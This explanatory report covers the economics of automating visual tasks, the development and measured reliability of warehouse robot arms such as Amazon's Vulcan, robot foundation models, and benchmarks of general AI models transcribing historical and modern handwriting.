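Svanberg and colleagues doubt that suppliers will reach this scale soon. Software that reads X-rays for broken bones may not work on ultrasound scans for cancer, even though O*NET treats both as one task. Suppliers also have to win over each customer, and the paper cites a sales blog that puts the success rate for business software sales as low as 20%. Firms may also refuse to share the pictures a supplier needs to train its software.

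### Choosing how much to automate

In the 2024 model, a firm must automate all of a task or none of it. Many of the systems in earlier sections automated only part of a task. The cheque reader passed nearly half of all cheques to operators, and the bank still considered it worth having. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can choose any level of accuracy and keep people for the remaining work. The study covers 420 visual tasks and uses a survey of 3,778 people who said they knew the tasks.

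To work out how much labour an imperfect system saves, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a part on a conveyor belt could be any of eight equally common types. A worker can identify it with three yes-or-no decisions, each of which halves the possibilities. If software narrows the choice to two types, one decision remains, and the system has saved two-thirds of the work. In general, the share saved is

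$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{required}}}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks, after the software has given its answer, and at the accuracy that workers normally reach. In the example, this is $(3-1)/(3-0)$.

In the formula, a worker's time is proportional to the number of decisions left. Li and colleagues support this assumption mainly with psychology experiments on reaction times. The formula probably overstates the saving in a factory, because a worker with one decision left still has to pick up the part or open the picture.

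A firm improves the system until the next reduction in uncertainty would cost more than the labour it saves. Li and colleagues estimated those costs by fine-tuning a network under 80 combinations of data, network size and number of categories. For a task with two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the visual work. A system with four times the data, five times the training and a network 20 times larger could replace 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same expansion raised the share from 35% to 75%, so the extra spending is more worthwhile on a complicated task.

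This table compares the two models. All the figures are shares of the pay for exposed work.

| Who shares one system | 2024 model | 2026 model | Part of the 2026 figure from full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

In the 2026 model, most of the saving comes from partial automation when each firm builds its own system. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their results support this only for firms that build alone. If everyone shares one system, the last few points of accuracy cost each user very little, and nearly all the saving comes from full automation. Even then, the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay.

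### Why the firm-level figure fell

The drop from 23% to 10.8% probably reflects changes in what the models measure and which costs they include. It does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The option of partial automation cannot explain most of the drop either, since firms in the newer model can still automate a task completely.

| | 2024 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
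| Accuracy required | That of the worst acceptable worker | That of a typical worker |
| Work the system can replace | The whole task | Only the visual part |
| Number of systems | One per task | One per visual subtask |
| Engineering cost over five years | $2.87 million | $3.49 million |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |

Each change makes automation less attractive to a single firm. If only half of a task is visual, for example, the possible saving halves but the engineering costs just as much. Inspecting a light truck involves about 20 checks, such as the oil level and the washer fluid, and the 2026 model includes data, training and computing costs for each one. The higher engineering cost is probably a minor factor, because the 2024 results changed little unless costs changed severalfold. Li and colleagues also count only the share of work that the software replaces, whereas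 in the older model all the pay for a task counts once the task is worth automating.

Both percentages depend heavily on the assumption that a firm building its own system must spend millions of dollars on engineers, and neither measures what firms have done.

### What a general model removes from the bill

That assumption is open to objection because many general models now accept pictures along with written instructions. A bakery could photograph its flour and ask whether it looks spoiled, without training a model. The price of using such models has also fallen much faster than the 22% a year that the 2024 paper assumed for computing.

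Cheaper computing alone would not change the results much, because computing is a small part of the cost. In Thompson and colleagues' example, it made up less than a tenth of the combined cost of data and computing. Both cost models already assume that the firm starts from an existing network. The objection matters only if general models remove the need for fine-tuning, and with it most of the spending on images and engineers.

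Svanberg and colleagues tested a version of this with free data and computing, and with the engineering reduced to two part-time engineers and a little expert advice. The system then cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. The share of exposed pay that was worth automating for single firms rose from 23% to 49%. In the bakery example, the smallest workforce that would justify the system fell from about 220 bakers to 55, which is still far too many for a small shop.

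Some systems now cost much less than that. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) describes a system for spotting shoplifting that uses ready-made models with no further training. Simple software on a local computer tracks people and their movements, and sends at most ten requests a minute to a larger general model. This lets 10 to 20 shops share one rented processor. For a shop with four cameras, the estimated cost is $30 to $85 a month, plus $200 to $500 for equipment. Commercial services cost $200 to $600 a month, but comparing the two overstates the saving, because the lower figure leaves out engineers, sales and staff to check the alarms. Even at $600 a month, though, a similar service for checking ingredients would cost a bakery $7,200 a year, half of the $14,400 it might save.

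A general model sold this way is a shared system, so the firm-level percentages do not apply to it. Where it works from instructions alone, the estimates of 88% and above are a better guide, though they still assume that everyone adopts it. Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they expected progress to slow and partly because model makers lack the necessary pictures. The second reason has held up better. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A general model may recognise a valve, but it cannot supply the right part number without the manufacturer's catalogue. Svanberg (2023) identifies data as the main cost of development in *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, the thesis behind the 2024 paper, and argues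 that this favours firms already doing the work.

A firm also needs labelled pictures to find out how often the system is wrong, even if it needs none for training. To be 95% sure that a system misses fewer than 1% of defects, a factory has to test it on about 300 defective parts without a single miss. If one part in 1,000 is defective, staff have to examine about 300,000 parts to find that many.

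Engineers also have to connect the software to the production line's cameras and to the equipment that removes bad parts. *Product Inspection Methodology via Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a separate computer for this, linked to the existing inspection system. Products and lighting change, so someone has to keep checking the results. The system in *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026) found every defect in its test with no false alarms. Its developers still allow for further fine-tuning at each site, because real defects are hard to collect and production lines differ.

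For a small firm, the saving may be the weakest part of the calculation. The bakery would still need all five bakers, so even a free general model would save the $14,400 only if the owner could cut their hours or give them other useful work.

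## Robot arms, from fixed stations to mixed bins, 1961 to 2026

An inspection camera can flag a cracked casting, but a person or machine still has to lift it off the line. Robot arms began moving parts in factories in 1961, decades before computers could recognise those parts. Engineers made this possible by arranging the work so that the arms didn't need to recognise anything.

### Repeating a taught path

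General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey in 1961. It lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine, a job that exposed people to burns and fumes. An operator taught it by moving the arm to each position and pressing a button, which stored the position on a magnetic drum. The robot then repeated the sequence until someone taught it a different job.

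By the end of the 1960s, GM was also using Unimates to weld car bodies, and Trallfa, a Norwegian wheelbarrow maker, had built an arm to paint its wheelbarrows. A painter led the arm through the strokes once, and it then repeated them on every wheelbarrow.

A welding arm does not need a camera because the factory has prepared everything around it. Clamps called fixtures hold each car body in almost exactly the same place, so the arm can repeat the same movements. Bodies of one model are alike, so the arm needs only one tool and one set of positions. A fence keeps people out, so the arm does not have to detect them. This preparation is expensive, and the factory has to redo much of it when the product changes. It pays when a factory makes many copies of the same product.

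Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the annual count by the International Federation of Robotics. That was 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. These totals include arms with and without cameras, so they don't show how many still simply repeat a taught path.

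The federation counts most robots outside manufacturing separately. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts nearly half of them in transport and logistics. Many of those are vehicles that carry goods, which is a different problem from picking them up.

### Why a mixed bin is harder

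An Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. Staff store them in pods, which are fabric shelving units about 2.5 metres tall, divided into small bins. A bin might contain a paperback, a bag of socks and two boxes of earbuds that differ only in colour. Elastic bands across the front stop things falling out when a mobile robot moves the pod.

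None of the welding shop's preparations apply here. The items have no fixed position, they differ in shape, and some hide others. Amazon's records give each product's size and weight only roughly, and size is of limited use for a bag of socks, which changes shape when pushed.

Touch matters more in handling mixed items than in welding. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon Robotics, told a 2025 conference that computers play chess superbly but "robots still kind of suck at moving the pieces on the board". According to Oitzman (2025), in *Amazon’s Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items*, Parness explained that an arm that can feel resistance can move quickly, react when it makes contact, and push on an obstacle to find out whether it is a pillow or a brick.

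A failed grasp may also knock over neighbouring items or drop something on the floor, so the next attempt starts from a different and often worse arrangement. By contrast, a cheque is unchanged when software fails to read it, and a clerk can read it a minute later. A confidence threshold can help only before the arm touches anything.

### One pick, step by step

Suppose a customer has ordered a bottle of shampoo that is in a bin with five other things. A camera photographs the bin in colour and measures the distance to each point. A neural network then outlines each object. To find the shampoo, the software can compare each outlined object with stored photographs of the product.

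Next, the software proposes many possible grasps, each with a point on the bottle and an angle of approach. It discards any that would make the arm hit the bin or another item, and a second network estimates each remaining grasp's chance of success. The arm tries the grasp with the highest estimate.

The choice of grasp depends on the tool. A suction cup needs only one exposed surface, but that surface has to be fairly smooth and airtight, so cups work well on boxes and bottles but badly on netting. Fingers can hold a net bag of oranges but need room on both sides of it. The Danish company ARLOG makes a robot that changes its own tools to suit the product, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Danish startup ARLOG develops AI picking robots for AutoStore warehouses* (2026).

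At high volume, the scoring step prevents many failed picks. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model that learned from the records of earlier picks which grasps tend to work. A programmer might instead tell the arm to take the highest parcel, or the one with the largest visible area, since a large parcel is easy to hold and moving it exposes the others. BTW Media, a trade publication, reports a live comparison with about 1.16 million picks for each method. The best learned ranking succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for a rule that aimed at the centre of the parcel, so it had nearly a fifth fewer failures.

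Once the software has chosen a grasp, it plans a path, moves the arm into place and switches on the vacuum. The air pressure shows whether the suction cup has sealed. A scale can detect whether the arm has picked up two items instead of one, and a camera or barcode reader can confirm that it has the right product. If something has gone wrong, the system takes a new picture and tries the next-best grasp. After a set number of failures, it passes the item to a person.

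### Contests and simulated grasps, 2015 to 2019

Amazon ran a public contest from 2015 to 2017 to encourage research on this problem. The rules changed each year, so the results are only loosely comparable.

| Year | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Technical University of Berlin | Picked ten of 12 items in 20 minutes |
| 2016 | Delft University of Technology and Delft Robotics | About 100 items an hour, with roughly one attempt in six failing |
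| 2017 | Australian Centre for Robotic Vision | 72% of grasps succeeded, at 30 seconds per attempt |

The first contest was much easier than warehouse work. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) notes that the organisers placed the objects side by side with space around them, whereas real warehouses pack bins tightly to save on rent. It puts the human standard at five to ten seconds per item, or 360 to 720 items an hour. The 2017 winner's figures work out to about 86 items an hour.

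The 2017 task was also harder because teams had trained their software on only half of the 32 items in advance and saw the other half just 45 minutes before their turn. A warehouse has the same difficulty every time it stocks a new product.

Training a network to judge grasps takes many examples, and robots produce them slowly. In 2016 Google reported that up to 14 arms had spent two months making about 800,000 attempts. Jeffrey Mahler, Ken Goldberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated the attempts instead for their 2017 system, Dex-Net 2.0. They placed about 1,500 three-dimensional computer models of objects on a virtual table. They then calculated from the physics of friction and force whether two fingers closing at a given point would hold the object, even if the position was slightly off. This gave them 6.7 million labelled examples.

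The examples were depth images, which record distances instead of colours. A simulated depth image looks much like a real one, so the network could go straight from simulation to a real robot. It succeeded on 93% of grasps of eight awkwardly shaped objects from its training data. A 2019 version, which could choose between fingers and suction, cleared bins of 25 unfamiliar objects at more than 300 picks an hour with over 95% reliability.

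Dex-Net could take whichever object was easiest, but a warehouse robot filling an order often has to retrieve a particular item, such as shampoo, even if it is at the back. Simulation also helps less when the contents of a bin squash and slide. Amazon's engineers trained their shelf-stocking robot on real attempts because they could not predict how soft items would move.

### What one failure in a hundred costs

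Take an arm that makes 600 picks an hour, a little faster than a typical person, and suppose that someone needs two minutes to sort out each failure. The number of arms that one person can look after is

$$\text{arms per person} = \frac{60}{\text{picks per hour} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{minutes per failure}}$$

| Success rate | Failures per arm per hour | Minutes of help per arm per hour | Arms per person |
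|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 99.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | about 17 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 50 |

An arm that succeeds on 95% of picks needs a full-time helper, so it saves no labour. At 99%, it saves four-fifths of the labour. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds few successful picks but cuts the remaining labour by nine-tenths.

The formula is optimistic because it leaves the helper no spare time. Failures come at random, so two arms will sometimes stop at once, and one has to wait. Under queueing theory's usual assumptions about how failures and repair times vary, one person with five arms at 99% would have only about 3.6 running on average. In a larger group, a smaller share of the arms is idle, and a person with 50 arms at 99.9% would have about 45 running.

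A warehouse can also shorten each intervention by having a helper look through the arm's camera and point to a better grasp, without walking over. If this took 15 seconds, one person could cover 40 arms at a 99% success rate. Many suppliers now include such remote help in their systems. The warehouse can also have the arm set a difficult item aside and carry on, which prevents a queue of arms waiting for help, but someone must then pick the item by hand later.

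### Amazon's arms

Amazon has more than a million robots, and most of them carry shelves or parcels. Its vice president for robotics, Scott Dresser, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand are arms that handle products or packages directly. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which relays the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), adds that the company expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026.

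The carrying robots date from 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva. They slide under a pod, lift it and bring it to a worker, who used to walk the aisles looking for products. Like the law that let banks exchange images of cheques, the robots eliminated a task instead of automating it, and people still did the reaching and grasping. Fortune (2024) reports that more than 75% of customer orders come from buildings with Amazon's robots, but as BTW Media points out, a person may still have picked, checked and packed every one of them.

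Robin is the most widely used of the arms. By 2024 it was in use in dozens of warehouses and had made three billion picks. Its task is relatively easy because someone has already put each product in a labeled box or envelope.

Sparrow moves individual products between containers. Fortune reports that it can handle 200 million different products, but BTW Media notes that this figure does not measure how often a pick succeeds. Oitzman reported in 2025 that Sparrow picked only from the top layer of a container, which avoids most of the problems caused by items lying on top of one another.

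Vulcan, the newest, works on the crowded fabric pods. One version puts items into the bins, and the other takes them out. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the products in its warehouses and calls for a person when it needs help. Two technical papers by the engineers who built it show what happens to the products it does attempt.

#### Putting items in

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers broke stowing an item into parts. A person holds back the elastic and the existing items with one hand and slides the new item in with the other. In the robot system, a separate machine pulls the elastic aside with a hook. The main arm's gripper has two paddles with conveyor belts on their inner faces, so it can feed an item into a narrow gap without pushing the arm in after it. A thin aluminium plank extends from the gripper to push the existing contents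 aside.

Before each attempt, software compares up to 32 waiting items with up to 52 bins and picks a combination. Putting an item into an empty space works about 91% of the time. Clearing a space with the plank is slower and works only 67% of the time. Including time lost to failures, each item takes about 12 seconds to stow directly and 23 seconds with the plank. But sending a pod away half full also wastes time, so the software attempts riskier stows when space is short.

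Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item did not go in but stayed in the gripper | 9.3% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.8% |
| The robot damaged an item | 0.2% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Similar speed does not mean that the robots replaced a similar number of people. When an item stays in the gripper, the robot can put it back in the queue and loses only the 18 to 20 seconds that such an attempt takes on average. But a person has to deal with the faults in the last three rows of the table. At 224 successful stows an hour, each robot makes about 261 attempts and causes 12 to 13 of these faults.

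Assuming, as before, that each fault takes two minutes to fix, three robots need about 75 minutes of human help an hour. They also need one person to check and load the incoming items, so stowing 672 items an hour takes almost 2.3 people. Stowing the same number by hand would take 2.8, so the robots save less than a fifth of the labour. If faults fell from 4.8% of attempts to 1%, the robots would save over half. The calculation leaves out maintenance, but it shows why Hudson and colleagues plan to focus on reducing faults rather than raising speed.

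The robots were meant to help workers as well as save labour. Workers need a stepladder to reach the top bins and are slower there. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster overall and would not need the ladders.

#### Taking items out

The version of Vulcan that retrieves items uses suction to pull them sideways off a shelf, which can drag neighbouring items out too. A robot lifting items from a box does not have this problem because gravity holds the neighbours down. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe a small conveyor that rises to just below the bin and catches whatever comes out. During the pull, the camera on the arm checks the item's position ten times a second, and the arm adjusts its path if the item shifts. These adjustments raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

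The 91% covers only the picks the arm attempted. Between January and March 2025, the warehouse assigned 6,561 requests to the station. The results per 1,000 requests were as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The arm delivered the right item | 715 |
| The software found no safe way to proceed | 194 |
| The arm tried and failed | 71 |
| The elastic bands did not open properly | 14 |
| System fault | 6 |

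So the station completed 71.5% of the work it received. Both percentages are legitimate, but the lower one is more useful to a warehouse manager, who has to assign people to the rest. Even the 71.5% leaves out requests that never reached the station. Software checks photographs of the bins in advance and holds back any request in which the item is hidden, wedged in or hard to identify. Before Park and colleagues added this check, the arm abandoned more than 60% of requests without attempting a pick. The system is meant to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If 80% passed the check and the station completed 71.5% of those, it would pick about 57% of everything customers ordered.

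Declining a pick is often the right decision, because a bad pick can cause more trouble than a skipped one. In about two-thirds of the failed attempts, the arm didn't get the item out. In about a quarter, it pulled out more than one item, and someone had to put the extras back. But when the arm declines a pick, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a manual station, and too many of these trips cause congestion, a problem that refusals don't create in a bank.

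Both versions were still operating on a small scale when the engineers measured them. The retrieval station handled a little over 12,000 requests in six months, or about 15 for each hour it ran. That rate reflects how much work Amazon gave it, not its top speed. The stowing robots had completed over 500,000 stows, but Amazon's staff stow by hand more than 14 billion times a year, so they would match the robots' total in about 19 minutes. In May 2025 Vulcan was in full operation only in Spokane and Hamburg. Amazon intends to use it more widely in 2027.

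Amazon also abandons robots that don't work out. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several arms working together. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it is keeping the underlying technology.

### Boxes from trucks and orders at night

The easiest way to make a picking robot more reliable is to give it simpler objects to handle. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads cardboard boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Their flat sides suit suction cups, and the robot can take whichever box is most convenient because all of them have to come out. It also does a job people dislike, lifting heavy boxes inside a metal container that may be very hot or cold.

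Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes by December 2026 and were unloading about 800,000 a week, at customers including DHL, Gap and Maersk. These are the company's own figures, reported in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). They show that customers use the robots heavily, but they don't measure how often a person has to climb into the container and help.

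Small orders are harder. MS Direct, a Swiss firm that stores and ships goods for online shops, is now a customer of the German company Sereact. Its largest warehouse holds more than 60,000 different products, and machines there already bring the bins to the picking stations. The first picking robot MS Direct tried did not recognise many of the products, and people went on picking at eight of the nine stations.

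Sereact's robot needs no preparation for each new product. It now picks and packs about 1,500 single-item orders a day and works through the night. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026), which relays an account by the industry group MassRobotics, reports that the robot paid for itself in about nine months. That is a real commercial result, but Swiss wages are high, and the same robot would take longer to pay for itself where wages are lower. Even if it ran every day, it would handle about 550,000 items a year, less than 2% of the 32 million that MS Direct moves.

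### Robot foundation models

Sereact's robot is part of a wider effort to build general models for robots, like those already built for text. These robot foundation models, also called vision-language-action models, are large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the shampoo in the box", and produce movements.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, so it can tell a shampoo bottle from a can of soup. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. To make a recording, a person steers an arm by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the position of each joint. The model learns to predict the next movements from the images and an instruction. Google's RT-2, from 2023, divided each direction of movement into 256 steps and treated the step numbers as words, so that a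 language model could produce them. Many later models have a separate, smaller network for the movements, which gives smoother motion.

Researchers hope that knowledge from the internet will carry over to objects the robot has never handled. RT-2 provided early evidence, succeeding in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for Google's previous model. In 2025 the US company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes not in its training data. Its performance improved as the number of training homes rose, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes.

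Those tests covered unfamiliar places more thoroughly than most commercial figures do, but a warehouse could not use a robot that fails on 38% of new objects. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* gives the highest success rate quoted by a supplier, over 99.7% for its warehouse robots. If a robot's first attempt at a pick fails, it switches from its initial model to a vision-language-action model with about 3.3 billion parameters, which runs on a server in the building. If that fails too, a person can guide the robot remotely.

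In this arrangement the general model, like the keyer in the postal system, handles only what the faster method rejects. If the first model succeeds on 97% of picks, the general model must complete nine out of ten of the rest to bring the overall rate to 99.7%. By the earlier arithmetic, at 600 picks an hour, that improvement would raise the number of arms one person can cover from fewer than two to about 17.

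The 99.7% rate is Brightpick's own figure and covers both familiar and new products. It would also be less impressive if customers kept awkward products away from the robot, as Amazon does. The MS Direct warehouse is better evidence on unfamiliar products, because an earlier robot failed there when it couldn't handle them. But orders per day measure useful work, and a robot can ship 1,500 orders whether it retries often or rarely.

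Amazon's engineers have also tried learned movements. Park and colleagues found that a policy trained in simulation succeeded about as often on a real robot as the motions they had programmed by hand, and it could recover from some near-failures, such as a grasp at the bottom of a stack. But they noted that a learned policy is harder to correct. An engineer can often find and fix the faulty step in a hand-programmed motion, but a learned policy has no such step, so the engineer has to retrain it and then check that it still does everything it did before.

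### What still holds back commercial use

The robots in daily use still handle only a limited range of products. Vulcan's retrieval arm lifts at most 2.27 kilograms, and the stowing robots do not handle liquids. Suction fails on items with only a narrow edge facing outwards, so Park and colleagues are trying a flat blade with air channels that could slide in beside them. Books are especially difficult for the stowing robots because their pages catch on the next item and fold back.

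How quickly a robot arm pays for itself depends on how many hours it works. Suppose an arm costs $150,000 and saves $25 of labour for each hour it runs. In a warehouse with one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it saves $50,000 a year and pays for itself in three years. With three shifts it takes one year. This is why suppliers have concentrated on the largest warehouses, and why MS Direct's robot works at night. ARLOG is aiming at businesses with a single shift and offers them flexible pricing. Its robots are in daily use in Danish warehouses, where staff at the same station pick whatever the robot can't, so the shelf doesn't have to be moved across the building.

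Buyers also have little independent evidence to rely on. Amazon makes its robots and is their main customer, and it does not publish what they cost or save. It can also redesign its buildings around them, which a firm in a rented warehouse can't do. BTW Media advises such firms to test a robot on their own products and to count every task they assign to it, including those it doesn't attempt, along with the time staff spend fixing problems.

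Humanoid robots are meant to work in spaces built for people, so they could in theory avoid the expense of redesigning a building. So far the largest schemes are mostly plans. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik said they intended to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the rollout depends on trials starting in 2027, in which Apollo must meet agreed targets for productivity and safety in jobs such as picking, packing and moving containers.

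## General models take over handwriting and forms, 2022 to 2026

General models have made more progress with handwriting than with picking robots. ChatGPT, which made such models famous in 2022, at first handled only text, but within about a year similar models could also process images. By late 2025 one of them could transcribe old letters in English about as accurately as a professional typist. It needed only a paragraph of instructions, whereas engineers had spent years building readers for envelopes and cheques.

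### How a general model reads a page

A purpose-built handwriting recogniser typically cuts a page into lines and reads each line with a network trained on labelled samples. Researchers measure its accuracy by the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Transkribus, a recogniser that many archives use, had a rate of about 8% on English documents in late 2025. The rate fell to around 3% if a user supplied dozens of transcribed pages from the same collection. Someone has to type those pages first, so the extra work is worthwhile only for a large collection.

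A general model needs no samples of the collection. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that an encoder first turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, which a second component converts into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the transcription piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the instruction, the picture and what it has already written. Early encoders worked with pictures only 224 to 384 pixels across and could miss small characters, but newer ones keep more detail.

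The language model helps resolve unclear handwriting, as the address directory did for the Postal Service. If a smudged word near the end of an 18th-century letter stands between "your" and "servant", it is probably "obedient". But unlike the directory, which listed real addresses, the model only estimates which words are likely, so it may replace an unlikely word the writer used with a likely one.

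### Fifty documents in English

In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025), the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy report testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 letters, legal documents, minutes and journal entries from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words in all. They told the model to copy the text exactly, including spelling mistakes, and ran it ten times on each document.

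| Model | Character error rate | Rate ignoring capitals, punctuation and similar differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 0.69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 2.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 7.47% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 11.9% |

Gemini 1.5 got about one word in five wrong. Eighteen months later, Gemini 3 Pro got 4.4% wrong on the strict measure and 1.3% on the lenient one.

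The comparison with typists comes from older research, in which experienced typists averaged a character error rate of 0.95% and novices 3.2%. Those typists were copying typed text, so they would probably have done worse on these letters.

About 61% of Gemini's mistakes replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling. Another 6% were wrong names and numbers, because context rarely shows whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766. Humphries and Leddy found no invented passages. They got the best results with the model's reasoning set to the minimum, perhaps because longer reasoning gives it more chances to abandon a correct first reading.

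A transcription with a low error rate can still contain serious mistakes. *Gemini as Transcriber* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro impressed the editors of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. But in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills, the model read "Vetos" as "Votes", a two-character error that drastically changed the meaning.

The choice of model also matters. When staff at the University of Virginia tried several models on police daybooks from the 1830s and 1840s, Gemini was the most accurate and Microsoft's Copilot got every name wrong, according to the university library's *Gamechanger*.

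### Comparing three models

Proofreading 10,000 words to find a hundred or so mistakes is slow. Humphries had earlier improved transcriptions by having a second model correct the first model's draft. This stopped working with newer models, because the second model introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

In Humphries's follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro made the main transcription of the same 50 documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 then transcribed them separately, and their versions served only to find doubtful words. Software flagged each place where either version differed from the main one, and a person compared the flagged words with the original page.

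The main transcription had 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. The software flagged 374 places, about 4% of the text, and these included 106 of the errors. Correcting those 106 left 33 wrong words in 10,060, or about two wrong words for every three documents.

Those 33 errors show the limits of the method. The other models all made the same mistake on nearly a quarter of Gemini's errors. If each misread a random 1.3% of words, all three would almost never get the same word wrong. The models tend to make the same corrections, such as changing "Mooss" to "Moose", and these accounted for about a third of the 33. Another third involved page numbers or damaged words. Only three were misread dates or numbers, but even a few of those would worry an accounts department.

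Humphries argues that transcriptions of this quality are good enough for most purposes, such as searching an archive, but not for a critical edition. The Taylor and Fillmore editors would accept a model's first draft but keep all their later checks. At least two people examine each letter, at least four times in total, and the editors don't expect AI to make this faster.

### Five hundred harder documents

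*WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported less favorable results. It tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, including medical records, private letters, business forms and calligraphy. Two-thirds were in simplified Chinese and most of the rest were in English. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer version of the one Humphries and Leddy had tested, scored 71.85 out of 100. People who read each document once without help scored 77.09.

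| Type of document | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Tables | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Formulas | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| Average of the three | 71.85 | 77.09 |

The model was well behind people on tables but ahead of them on ordinary text. The average gives each document type equal weight, although nearly three-quarters of the documents were ordinary text. If the average were weighted by the number of documents, the model would score about 73.6 and people about 72.4.

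The scoring also favours guessing. A person who cannot read a character may write a question mark, which counts as a mistake just as a wrong guess does, whereas a lucky guess counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues also think the models gained on text partly by following the required format more closely.

One hospital note shows why guessing is dangerous. The doctor diagnosed inflamed abdominal lymph nodes, acute enteritis and inflammation at the end of the small intestine. Gemini got the third diagnosis right but replaced the other two with diverticulitis and polyps. The doctor told the patient to continue their medicine without naming it, but Gemini added the names of two drugs and a dose. The person who read the note put question marks where it was illegible.

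Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what share of errors are of this kind. They used another language model to check whether each wrong passage was more probable text than the correct one. This was true of 78% of Gemini's errors by length and 49% of people's. Most of that difference comes from tables and formulas, and for ordinary text the figures are 71% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure can count harmless differences in formula notation as errors of this kind. The percentages also don't show how many errors Gemini or people made.

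The two studies are compatible. The 50 documents were English prose of the kind two historians normally read, while the 500 included tables, formulas and handwriting that people also found hard. In both studies, the best model transcribed prose about as well as people did. Invented text seems to become a problem when the handwriting gives the model too little information, which may be why Humphries and Leddy saw none.

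Historians have since begun using newer models for more than transcription. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, describes using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to decode 17th-century letters. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's latest model can research open historical problems from start to finish. Accurate transcription matters more in such work, because one misread date can introduce errors into every later step.

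### Other languages and scripts

Results vary far more outside modern handwriting and recent English. In *METATR*, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) dispute the claim that handwriting recognition is solved. They tested 16 systems on 453 images of pages and paragraphs in 29 languages, 63% of them handwritten. Gemini 3 Pro was again the best on handwriting, but its character error rate was 28.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 31.2%.

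| Documents | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern English handwriting | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| English manuscripts from the DIY History project | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Modern Chinese handwriting | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| French personal writings, 1914 to 1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Dutch ships' logs, 16th to 18th centuries | 49.7% | 27.8% |
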